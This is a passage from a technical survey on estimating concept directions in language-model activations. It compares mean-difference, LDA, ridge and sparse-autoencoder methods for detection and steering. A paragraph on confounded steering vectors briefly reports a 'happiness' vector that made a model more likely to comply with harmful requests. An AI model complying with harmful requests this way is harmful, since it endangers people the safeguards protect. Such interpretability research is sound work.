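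The condition applies to the product Σ⁻¹Δ, so Δ itself may be dense. In the same example, suppose Δ is (1, 0.8). The concept shifts both coordinates, but the second moves only as much as its correlation with the first would predict, so it adds no information and Σ⁻¹Δ is (1, 0). The original Δ = (2, 0) is sparse, but its product with Σ⁻¹ is not. Keeping only the coordinates where the class means differ, as Fan and Fan do, would discard the second coordinate, which LDA uses to cancel noise.

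Cai and Liu tested the method on simulated data with 200 training examples per class. The concept changed the means of ten coordinates by 1 each. These are the error rates in 800 dimensions:

| Covariance | LPD | LDA with pseudoinverse | Diagonal rule | LDA with true Σ and Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations 0.5 | 2.5% | 17.2% | 39.6% | 1.3% |
| Mostly dense inverse | 14.9% | 32.1% | 45.6% | 3.1% |
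| Correlations that fade with distance | 19.9% | 34.4% | 29.7% | 16.6% |

LPD's error is furthest from the best possible error in the second row, where more than 88% of the entries of Σ⁻¹Δ are nonzero. The comparison omits ridge-regularized LDA, which would be a stronger competitor than the pseudoinverse. The simulations also place the structure in the same coordinates that LPD uses, so a random rotation of the data would remove the sparsity LPD relies on without changing the error of pseudoinverse LDA.

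Other sparse discriminants depend on the basis in the same way. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes one from 2012 that fits the labels by least squares with a sparsity penalty. The case for using these methods on activations is therefore strongest at layers where there is independent evidence that single neurons are meaningful.

### The two vectors of a dictionary unit

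An SAE computes a sparse code a from an activation and then rebuilds the activation from it:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting how many units are active, either through a penalty or by keeping only the largest values. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) interprets the columns of W_dec as feature directions and the entries of a as feature strengths. These correspond to f_j and z_j in the additive model.

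Each unit therefore has an encoder row, which acts as a filter, and a decoder column, which acts as a pattern. A perfect SAE for the cat example would have the decoder columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which recover z_cat and z_happy exactly. As with any filter and pattern, the encoder row suits detection and the decoder column suits steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses the standard steering method, which rescales the decoder column to length 1 and adds a multiple of it at every token.

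A good decoder column shows how activations change with a feature, but later layers may not respond to it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) notes that individual units vary widely in how useful they are for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates units that mainly respond to the input from units that mainly affect the output, and argues that earlier work got weak results because it chose the wrong units. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the weights partly predict how steerable a unit is, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in magnitude between steerability and how crowded the decoder columns are around the unit.

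Another method uses the labels to select a combination of units. It takes the difference in mean code between the two labelled sets, keeps the k largest entries and adds up the matching decoder columns, weighted by those entries. The result is the mean difference limited to k units. In the confounded version of the cat example, where Δ is (1.3, 0.4), a perfect SAE splits Δ into cat with coefficient 1 and happiness with coefficient 0.5, and keeping only the larger (k = 1) gives f_cat. But if the two sets differed more in happiness than in cats, the method would choose happiness, so somebody still has to check what the chosen units represent.

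Some evidence suggests that sparse estimators help with steering. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) compared a direction rebuilt from SAE decoder columns with the raw mean difference, using the same clinical notes, layers and strengths for both. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the mean difference didn't help at any strength, while the SAE direction gave a small gain, at most 0.038. On II-Medical-8B, both helped, and the SAE direction was about 70% more effective. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mean difference did harm at every positive strength, and the SAE direction helped only at small ones. The paper attributes the SAE direction's advantage to components of the raw mean difference that correlate with the concept but play no part in the model's computation. This explanation fits the results, but three models and one kind of text are a narrow basis for preferring SAE directions in general.

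### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the most thorough test of SAE units for detection. They collected 113 binary classification datasets, on subjects from grammar to front-page headlines, and used last-token activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE units whose mean activity differed most between the classes and fitted L1-penalized logistic regression to them. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million units.

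The competing methods, which worked on the raw activations, were ridge-penalized logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. With so many methods, the best test score would partly reflect luck, so the experimenters chose one method per dataset by validation AUROC and then measured its test AUROC. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the results.

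| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; slightly lower average AUROC |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% with the concept | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
| Changed texts | 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

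The result for few examples is the most damaging, because a good basis should help most when examples are scarce. One possible reason is that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a probe on its units loses whatever the SAE fails to capture. Choosing 16 units also requires labels, and the choice is unreliable with ten examples.

The changed texts show that a unit can detect a narrower concept than it appears to. One unit detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

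In an earlier study, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They took each unit's maximum across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that doing the same raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but their baseline still used only the last token. When they also allowed a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

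SAE probes did well in one case, the CoLA dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On the disputed sentences, a classifier using a single SAE unit matched the vote considerably better than ordinary logistic regression did. A single-unit classifier has little capacity to fit annotators' mistakes. However, logistic regression also identified many of the mislabelled sentences, and SAE probes had no such advantage when the label errors were random.

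Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. They also accept that even a perfect dictionary might help a probe only a little, so poor probing results don't prove that the units are wrong. Sparse estimators still have the advantage of interpretability. Klindt and colleagues describe an older experiment on word embeddings in which people tried to find the word that didn't belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time for raw coordinates and 71% for sparse ones.

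### Absorption and hedging

SAEs can learn the wrong features even when the additive model holds exactly. In absorption, a unit for a general feature does not activate when a more specific unit is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied units that detect a word's first letter. One unit in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B responded to most words starting with S, but not to "short". A separate unit for "short" carried the information instead. Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main unit's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Switching off the "short" unit strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the unit.

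The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular unit directions, each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate unit for each needs a total activity of 2 to represent the word "short". If the "short" unit's decoder column points along the sum of the two directions, that unit alone reconstructs the activation with an activity of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training pushes the SAE toward the second solution, which has the lower penalty.

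Absorption makes the general "starts with S" unit an unreliable detector, because its encoder now has exceptions. The general unit's decoder column can remain correct, but steering with the "short" unit also adds "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and no SAE unit matched a logistic probe at detecting first letters.

Hedging has the opposite cause, too few units. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single unit on two perpendicular features. The first was active in 25% of examples, and the second was active in 20% of those and never without the first. The unit should have learned only the first feature, but it also included the second at about a quarter of the first's weight.

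A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose the unit reads and writes along one direction of length 1, with components c and s on the two features, and ignore the biases. The reconstruction error is lowest when the average squared projection is highest. The first feature appears alone in 20% of examples and with the second in 5%, so this average is

0.20c² + 0.05(c + s)²

The maximum is at s/c = 0.24. This is also the direction with the largest average squared activation, so the single unit behaves much like a principal component. If the features tend to exclude each other, the unit includes a negative amount of the second feature. If they are independent, the unit doesn't mix them this way, although the decoder's offset absorbs part of the feature the unit leaves out.

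Hedging affects both the encoder and decoder, so it harms detection and steering. Researchers measured it in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B by adding 64 units to trained SAEs, continuing training and checking whether the old decoder columns moved along the new ones. In Gemma, they moved more than expected by chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 units, and much more in narrow SAEs. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few units must reconstruct activations by themselves, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

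Chanin and colleagues suspect hedging is a main reason SAEs perform worse than supervised methods, including on AxBench, a benchmark of detection and steering. Their experiments show that hedging is widespread but don't measure how much of the gap it explains.

### Sparse coding for each text

An SAE's encoder makes one quick guess at which units are active. Sparse coding solves the problem afresh for each activation. Given a dictionary D, whose columns are feature directions, it finds the code z that minimises

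½‖h − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁

FISTA, a standard algorithm, starts with z at zero. Each iteration changes z to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks every entry towards zero, and the algorithm usually runs for 100 to 300 iterations. Unlike an SAE encoder, it can change which features are active between iterations.

Sparse coding can separate features that no linear score can. If the cat example had a third feature, "question", with direction (−0.6, 0.8), a linear cat detector would have to be perpendicular to both "happy" and "question", and only the zero vector is. But if each text has only one active feature, every activation lies on one of three lines, and the line identifies the feature. In general, if texts have up to k active features, every set of 2k or fewer dictionary columns must be linearly independent. Otherwise two different codes, each with at most k active features, could produce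 the same activation.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested sparse coding on synthetic data with a known dictionary. They withheld some combinations of features from training and used them for testing. With the true dictionary, sparse coding gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the inference step is sound when the dictionary is right.

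SAE dictionaries were often wrong. With 100 features, the average cosine between the learned columns and the true ones ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the type of SAE. Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the SAE's dictionary barely improved recovery of the features, so most of the error came from the dictionary. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between finding codes by FISTA and updating the columns, reached cosines above 0.9. Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of units active, did about as well at this size. With 5,000 features, neither SAEs nor classical dictionary learning found the right directions, and cosines were between about 0.2 and 0.35. A wrong dictionary is a bigger problem for steering than a poor encoder, because the decoder column is the vector we would add.

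Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so the experimenters could compare the methods only on detection. They trained logistic probes on three kinds of input from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for eight text classification datasets. Average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 95.6% with raw activations and 94.6% with a Top-K SAE. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat raw activations on six. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, sparse coding reached 92.4% and both alternatives reached 92.2%.

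These tests used new texts of the same kind as the training texts, so they don't show whether sparse coding keeps the advantage it had on synthetic data when real concepts appear in new combinations. The sparse-coding detector is also no longer a single direction, because the code depends nonlinearly on h. It used 200 FISTA iterations per activation over a dictionary of 16,384 columns and gained 0.2 percentage points over a linear probe, which needs one dot product.

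## How uneven variance distorts each estimator

Anisotropy combines two separate problems, a large offset shared by all activations and unequal variance across directions. The offset is easy to remove, but unequal variance is harder to deal with because it affects each estimator differently.

### The common offset

If every activation includes the same vector b, both class means include it too, and it cancels in their difference. The within-class covariance Σ doesn't depend on b either, because we subtract each class's mean before computing it. Adding b shifts every detection score by the constant wᵀb, which changes the best threshold but not AUROC.

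The offset doesn't cancel if we steer with the mean activation of one set of texts and subtract nothing. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) computed the mean activations of GPT-2 XL on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. They then found the words whose output vectors had the largest dot products with each mean. The top five were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the mean activation on general training text, the top words for fantasy became "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

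They called this subtraction mean-centring. In GPT-J, steering with centred vectors raised average accuracy on six simple tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating into French. Centring didn't help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers didn't predict where it would help.

Mean-centring is a mean difference with general text as the comparison set. If a share q of the general text has the concept, and the texts are otherwise alike on average, the result is (1 − q)Δ. Mean-centring saves the work of collecting contrasting examples, but general text usually differs from the target texts in many ways besides the concept.

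More recent work compares concepts with one another instead. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then projected out the principal components that explained half the variance in activations on emotionally neutral text. The projection reduced fluctuations between tokens in the detection scores, but the main findings also held without it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies the same projection to open models, using 40 neutral stories.

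The projection corrects for unequal variance, not the offset, and it can turn a pattern into a filter. In the cat example, within-class variance is greatest along f_happy. Projecting f_happy out of f_cat leaves (0.64, −0.48), a multiple of (1, −0.75), the vector that measures the cat feature without interference from happiness. Its d′ is 2.53, compared with 1.47 for the mean difference and 2.59 for LDA. But, as before, adding this vector to an activation also removes happiness.

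Projection can still improve steering in practice. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average of all the class means from the target class's mean, then keeps only the part that lies in directions where the target class varies more than the others do. On AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2, this raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 0.48 with the mean difference to 0.84. Part of the gain came from tuning the projection for each concept, and with fixed settings the score was 0.70. The subtraction and the projection each helped separately.

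Centring removes only what all the classes share. When Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the examples from one group of topics, the centred vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction and its steering score fell by 46%. With the projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%.

### Unequal variances and the mean difference

However uneven the variances are, the population mean difference is still the correct pattern, and the estimate Δ̂ equals it on average. But the sampling error isn't spread evenly over directions. Along a unit vector u, the error in Δ̂ has variance

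uᵀΣu (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

so a direction that holds 90% of the within-class variance also receives 90% of the expected squared error.

Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 100 along one direction and 1 along every other. The true Δ has a component of 10 along the wide direction and 3 along one of the others. With 100 examples per class, the error along the wide direction has a standard deviation of 14, so the estimated component has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. The errors along the other 999 directions combine into a vector only about 4.5 long.

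A control experiment by Sadeghi and Becker seems to show the same effect in real models. They shuffled the labels in one model so that its mean difference was pure sampling error. They then used a linear map to carry this vector into a second model and compared it with that model's real mean difference. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions normally have cosines close to zero, but the 95th percentile of the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 in ten of the twelve comparisons. This is probably because noise and real differences both fall largely in the same few directions, although the linear map may also contribute.

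Unequal variance makes the mean difference a worse detector even when we know Δ exactly. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the classes are 3 standard deviations apart along the narrow direction and 0.1 apart along the wide one. The mean difference still gives the wide direction more than three times the weight of the narrow one, because Δ has a larger component along it. Its d′ is 0.11 and its AUROC is 0.53, while LDA has a d′ of 3.00 and an AUROC of 0.98.

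Ridge regularization fixes most of this without an accurate estimate of every variance. The average variance τ is 11 in this example, although 999 of the 1,000 directions have a variance of 1. At λ = τ, ridge gives almost no weight to the wide direction and, like the mean difference, treats all the others alike, giving a d′ of 2.82. This may partly explain why Sadeghi and Becker found that detection worked best near λ = τ in models with very different variances.

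### Changing the units

Unregularized LDA gives the same detection scores in any coordinates, but the other estimators depend on the units. If a matrix A turns each activation h into Ah, the mean-difference score becomes ΔᵀAᵀAh and the ridge score becomes

Δᵀ(Σ + λ(AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹h

The table shows what happens when we multiply a single coordinate by c and estimate the direction again.

| Estimator | Effect on detection |
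|---|---|
| LDA | None |
| Mean difference | The original coordinate gets c² times its former weight |
| Ridge | The penalty on the original coordinate falls by a factor of c² |
| L1-penalized | The penalty on the original coordinate's weight falls by a factor of c |

Suppose a concept raises two uncorrelated coordinates by 1 and 2, and both have a within-class variance of 1. The mean difference and LDA both have an AUROC of 0.94. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, the activations contain the same information, but the AUROC of the mean difference falls to 0.77.

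Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting therefore changes the estimator, and anyone who reports a "mean difference" or a "ridge probe" should say whether they did this. Standardizing corrects only for differences in variance between individual coordinates. In the cat example, the two coordinates have similar variances, 0.46 and 0.74, so standardizing changes little, even though the variance along f_happy is 11 times the variance across it.

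Units affect filters differently when the filters are used to estimate a displacement. In a toy example by Pahde and colleagues, a concept moves points along the x-axis, and the noise is equal along both axes. They then multiply every x value by 1,000. The mean difference still finds the concept's direction, which remains the x-axis. A logistic classifier's weight on x, however, shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so a small weight on y that arose by chance now dominates the vector. If the classifier is unpenalized, its scores stay the same, so the rescaling only makes it a worse estimate of the displacement. In the image network VGG16, rescaling the features brought the filters closer to the true concept direction, but the mean difference was closer under every kind of preprocessing that Pahde and colleagues tried.

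### Outlier dimensions in language models

In language models, much of the unequal variance comes from a few coordinates with very large values. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of the GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, very few principal components together held over 90% of the variance, but the variance spread out again in the last layers. Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 showed no such sudden concentration.

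Li and Subramani also report that steering grammatical features, such as past tense, was less effective in the layers where variance collapsed, even though probes there stayed accurate. They judged steering by adding a mean difference to the activation and checking whether a linear classifier changed its prediction, so the result doesn't show how the model's own output would have changed.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports outliers in every model it examines, including Mistral, Falcon and several generations of LLaMA, although they are more dispersed in OPT-6.7B. The largest values often occur at the first token. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found that the first token's activation was up to 310 times the usual length in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 2, and up to 11 times in Gemma-3-12b, at layer 7. They were measuring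 the similarity between a model's layers, using activations averaged over all the tokens of each text. Gemma seemed to be the one exception among sixteen models, but it followed the same pattern as the others once they rescaled every token's activation to the same length.

Averaging over tokens can cause a similar problem for concept directions. If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's activation is the same in every text, because these models compute each token's activation only from that token and earlier ones. An average over T tokens includes 1/T of the marker's activation. If that activation has 310 times the usual norm, it contributes 6.2 times the usual norm to the average of a 50-token text, but 3.1 times for a 100-token text. The averages then vary strongly with text length, and if texts with the concept tend to be longer, the resulting difference in averages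 becomes part of Δ. Leaving the first token out of the average, or using only the last token's activation, avoids this.

Outlier dimensions may have a function in the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that they help models predict frequent tokens. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the information that determines their output. The outliers reappeared inside that channel, again in fixed dimensions at the start token, and grew stronger when training pushed the channel to be sparse. Giving outlier dimensions a low weight in a detector doesn't change the model's activations, but setting those dimensions to zero as the model runs could damage its output.

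### Gemma's mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker's results for Gemma-3-12B are the clearest example of unequal variance affecting a concept direction. Gemma's τ was 400,000 to 700,000 times that of LLaMA-3.1-8B. This ratio alone wouldn't hurt detection, since multiplying every coordinate by the same number doesn't change the direction of Δ or its AUROC. But Gemma's mean difference was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. The best ridge directions, built from the same Δ̂, reached 0.97 and 0.98.

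Gemma's mean difference still steered the model. For truthfulness, it steered about as strongly as Qwen's when their side effects were similar. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers the model, and a smaller one that does both.

Their main evidence comes from testing whether behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δ. If it does, the cosine between w_λ and Δ, together with the strength that the side-effect limit allows, should predict how well w_λ steers. For truthfulness at λ = 10τ, the predicted effect of w_λ was 74% of Δ's effect in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen, and the measured values were 74% and 80%. In Gemma the predicted value was 53%, but the measured value was 107%. So in Gemma, the ridge direction w_λ leaves out much of Δ without losing any of Δ's effect.

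Another result fits this explanation. The sentiment mean differences of LLaMA and Qwen, when transferred into Gemma, had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they steered about 70% as well as it did.

This evidence is indirect, because Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the component alone. The component could be a real difference between the two sets of texts, or sampling error in high-variance directions.

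### How far a push leaves the usual range

A push of a given length can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. The Mahalanobis size of the push a·v takes this into account:

a√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

For a push along an eigenvector of Σ, this size is the push's length divided by the standard deviation in that direction. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a push of length 1 has size 0.01 along the wide direction and 1 along any other eigenvector.

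In the earlier two-dimensional example, with Δ = (2, 0), variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, a push of length 1 along Δ has size √(1/0.36) = 1.67. A push of the same length along the LDA direction, (1, −0.8), has size 2.22, close to the maximum of 2.24 for any direction. LDA gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little, and pushing along those directions soon produces activations unlike those the model normally produces.

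Where a push ends matters as well as its size. Adding Δ to the average activation without the concept gives exactly the average with it. From the same starting point, a push of the same length along the LDA direction ends 1.56 Mahalanobis units from the average with the concept.

Suppose the later layers read the concept from the activation h by computing βᵀh. Among pushes of a given Mahalanobis size, the one along Σβ raises βᵀh the most. If β is the LDA direction, Σβ is parallel to Δ. So if Mahalanobis size is the right way to measure a push, Δ is the most efficient direction to push in, even when the model reads the concept exactly as the best detector does.

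*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance to set the steering strength separately for each token. The method moves the activation as far as possible along the mean difference while keeping it within the distance of the target class's mean that contains 95% of that class's examples. If no strength keeps the activation within that distance, the method uses the one that brings it closest to the mean. Across six models and seven datasets, it had an average rank of 1.67 among four methods, compared with 2.52 and 3.07 for mean-difference steering at two fixed strengths. However, it also chooses which layers to steer, so the distance limit may not account for the whole improvement.

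Vogels and colleagues compute the distance after reducing the activations to their main principal components. This makes Σ easier to estimate, but it discards the low-variance directions, where a push of a given length has the largest Mahalanobis size. Their limit can therefore miss the departures that would be largest under the full distance.

How well Mahalanobis size measures whether a change is realistic also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that a steering vector is optimal by assuming, among other things, that all activations at the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean are equally likely. Sparse features violate this assumption. In the earlier example, happiness has a strength of 20 in 1% of texts and is absent from the rest. Adding 10 units to an unhappy text has size 5 and produces an activation unlike any real one. Adding 20 units has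 size 10 but produces an activation like that of an ordinary happy text.

The common offset becomes a problem again when experimenters set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, as Sadeghi and Becker, Sofroniew and colleagues, and Xenos and colleagues do. Activations had a length of about 10 in Sadeghi and Becker's LLaMA model and about 40,000 in Gemma. In Gemma, within-class variance accounts for only 1–2% of the squared length, which suggests that nearly all the rest is offset. Steering by a tenth of the activation's length shifts it by about 10 times the typical standard deviation, √τ, in LLaMA and 50 to 60 times in Gemma. At that strength, Gemma's side effects were about 100 times too large, so Sadeghi and Becker reduced the strength to a tenth of that value.

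### Measuring the effect in a particular model

We could test how much unequal variance matters for a given concept and layer by removing the high-variance part of Δ̂. We would find the directions of greatest within-class variance on separate texts, then remove the components of Δ̂ along the top 1, 2, 4 and 8 of them. After each removal, we would measure AUROC on held-out texts and how well the remaining vector steers at equal side effects. We should also steer with the removed part alone.

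If AUROC rises and steering stays the same, the removed part is like the component Sadeghi and Becker infer in Gemma. If steering gets weaker, the later layers use those directions, so the steering vector should keep them. If neither changes, unequal variance in those directions isn't a practical problem for that concept.

If split-half agreement is low, the removed part is mostly sampling error, and more examples will shrink it. If agreement is high, the two sets of texts really differ in those directions, and more examples of the same kind won't help.

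## How superposition and confounded data distort each estimator

Confounds and interference both mix other features into a concept's direction or its score. Confounds come from the examples, so they can occur even if all the features have perpendicular directions, and better examples can prevent them. Interference comes from overlapping directions in the network, so it affects detection even with perfectly balanced examples.

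### Confounds in the mean difference

As shown earlier, the additive model gives Δ = Σ_j δ_j f_j, where δ_j is the difference in feature j's average strength between the two sets. This difference doesn't depend on how much the feature directions overlap, so feature j contributes to Δ exactly when δ_j is nonzero, whether f_j is almost parallel or perpendicular to the concept's direction.

Many small confounds can together pull Δ far from the concept's direction. Suppose the features' directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the concept has a gap of 1, and ten confounds each have a gap of 0.5. Δ then has length √(1 + 10 × 0.25) = 1.87, so its cosine with the concept's direction is 1/1.87 = 0.53. A hundred confounds with gaps of just 0.1 would lower the cosine to 0.71.

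### When adjusting for covariance helps

Suppose that, in the same example, noise has variance 0.1 in every direction and each of the ten confounds adds variance 1 within each class. The concept is either present or absent, so it adds no variance within a class. LDA divides the concept's component of Δ by 0.1, giving 10, and each confound's component by 1.1, giving 0.45. The cosine with the concept's direction rises to 0.99.

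If the confounds are constant within each class, as when every text with the concept has the same layout, all the variances are 0.1. LDA then gives the same direction as Δ, and the cosine stays at 0.53. If instead the concept's strength varies within each class (with variance 1) and the confounds don't, LDA does worse than Δ, because it shrinks the concept's component and keeps the confounds. The table gives each estimator's cosine with the concept's direction in the three cases.

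| Estimator | Only the confounds vary | Neither varies | Only the concept varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ridge, λ = τ | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| LDA | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference limited to one unit of a perfect SAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures come from the additive model, not from measurements on a network. In this model, adjusting for covariance removes confounds that vary a lot within each class but leaves constant ones in. The ridge results in the first column may partly explain why some directions between Δ and LDA steer better than Δ. The SAE succeeds in all three cases because its dictionary is perfect and the concept happens to have the largest gap. Trained SAEs often have dictionaries that are far from perfect.

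LDA's objective doesn't favor removing a constant confound, since the confound helps predict the labels. In the middle column, the confounds raise the best possible d′ from 3.2 to 5.9. Held-out examples from the same source contain the same confounds, so a high AUROC on those examples doesn't show that the direction is free of them.

The same caution applies to a statistic that otherwise predicts steering well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* divides the squared length of Δ by the two classes' total within-class variance. Across 38 datasets and six models, this signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the mean difference steered. To find out why, the researchers generated synthetic activations with a known concept direction and many overlapping features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between Δ̂ and the true direction,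 but only −0.01 with the largest overlap between features.

That fits the formula for Δ, in which overlap doesn't matter. But the other features in this test acted as random noise, so they caused sampling error rather than systematic confounding. A constant confound would make the ratio misleading. In the middle column of the table, adding the ten confounds raises the ratio from 0.45 to 1.59, while the cosine with the concept falls from 1 to 0.53.

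### Confounds in real steering vectors

The two sets of texts often differ in several ways at once. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared wording, answer format and task framing, and treats the choice of contrasting texts as a central problem in steering. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that steering LLaDA, a diffusion language model, towards formality produced loops of "president of the Senate" instead of formal reviews. This happened because the features chosen for formality responded to the vocabulary of particular subjects.

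A confound can also come from the model's own mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors that contrast a model's correct and incorrect answers on whether one sentence follows from another. If most of the errors share one answer label, the correct and incorrect sets differ in their labels as well as in reasoning quality. The mean difference then pushes the model towards one label. Replacing it with the first principal component of the contrasting activations didn't solve the problem.

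Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried to decompose such vectors in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They paired each activation from the concept set with its nearest neighbour in the other set and trained a small SAE on the differences. The mean difference between unsafe and safe answers contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

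They also describe cases where steering had side effects, such as a "happiness" vector that made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Confounded data could cause this, but happiness might also affect whether the model complies through computations in later layers, in which case even a perfect happiness vector would have the same effect.

### Interference when features overlap

Let the examples now be balanced, so that Δ is a multiple of the concept's direction f_c. Shi and colleagues split the score into three parts:

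wᵀh = (wᵀf_c) z_c + Σ_{j≠c} (wᵀf_j) z_j + wᵀε

The first is the signal, the second is interference, and the third is noise. There are three natural choices for w. The first choice is f_c itself, which ignores the other features. The second reduces interference by using the row for feature c in the pseudo-inverse of F, the matrix whose columns are all the feature directions. If these directions are linearly independent, which requires no more features than dimensions, this vector is perpendicular to all the other features and interference disappears. If they are dependent but span the space, the vector is (FFᵀ)⁻¹f_c. The third choice is Σ⁻¹f_c, the LDA direction for balanced data.

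The LDA direction Σ⁻¹f_c points the same way as (FFᵀ)⁻¹f_c if the other features are uncorrelated, have equal variances and span the space, and there is no noise. Otherwise, LDA cancels the features that vary most and leaves more interference from the rest. It also doesn't require knowing the other features' directions.

The cat example shows what happens when features outnumber dimensions, because it has a third feature, "question", in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The table gives AUROCs when feature strengths are Gaussian, happiness has variance 1, and the noise is the same as before.

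| Features other than cat | f_cat | Pseudo-inverse | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Happy, and question with variance 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Happy, and question with variance 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

In the second row, "happiness" and "question" overlap with "cat" equally but with opposite signs. Turning w away from "happiness" turns it towards "question", so no linear score does better than f_cat. LDA helps in the third row because "question" varies little. The pseudo-inverse doesn't account for this because it uses only the directions.

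Shi and colleagues give lower bounds on the error of reading m features from d dimensions. Suppose all the directions have length 1, the feature strengths are uncorrelated with variance 1, and there is no noise. Reading every feature with its own direction then leaves a total squared error of at least m(m − d)/d, while the best linear readout leaves at least m − d. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the average error per feature is at least 9 for the first method and at least 0.9 for the second.

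The pseudo-inverse's much lower squared error does not always mean better detection. When the directions are spread so evenly that both limits hold exactly, the pseudo-inverse vector is f_c multiplied by d/m. This scaling shrinks the score, which reduces the squared error but leaves AUROC unchanged.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension as h = z₁ − z₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. No linear readout explains more than half the variance of either feature. If we set negative values to zero, h gives z₁ exactly unless both features are active, so the explained variance approaches 100% as p shrinks. Detecting z₁ doesn't require this nonlinear step, because texts without feature 1 score 0 or −1 and most texts with it score 1, so a threshold on h separates them well. With p = 0.05, the AUROC of h is 0.98.

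Confounding and interference can also combine. If the cat texts are happier by 0.5 on average, Δ is (1.3, 0.4) and the LDA direction is proportional to (1, −0.57). The table compares the effect of one unit of happiness on each score with the effect of a cat being present.

| Estimator | Balanced examples | Happier cat texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| LDA | 0.08 | 0.14 |

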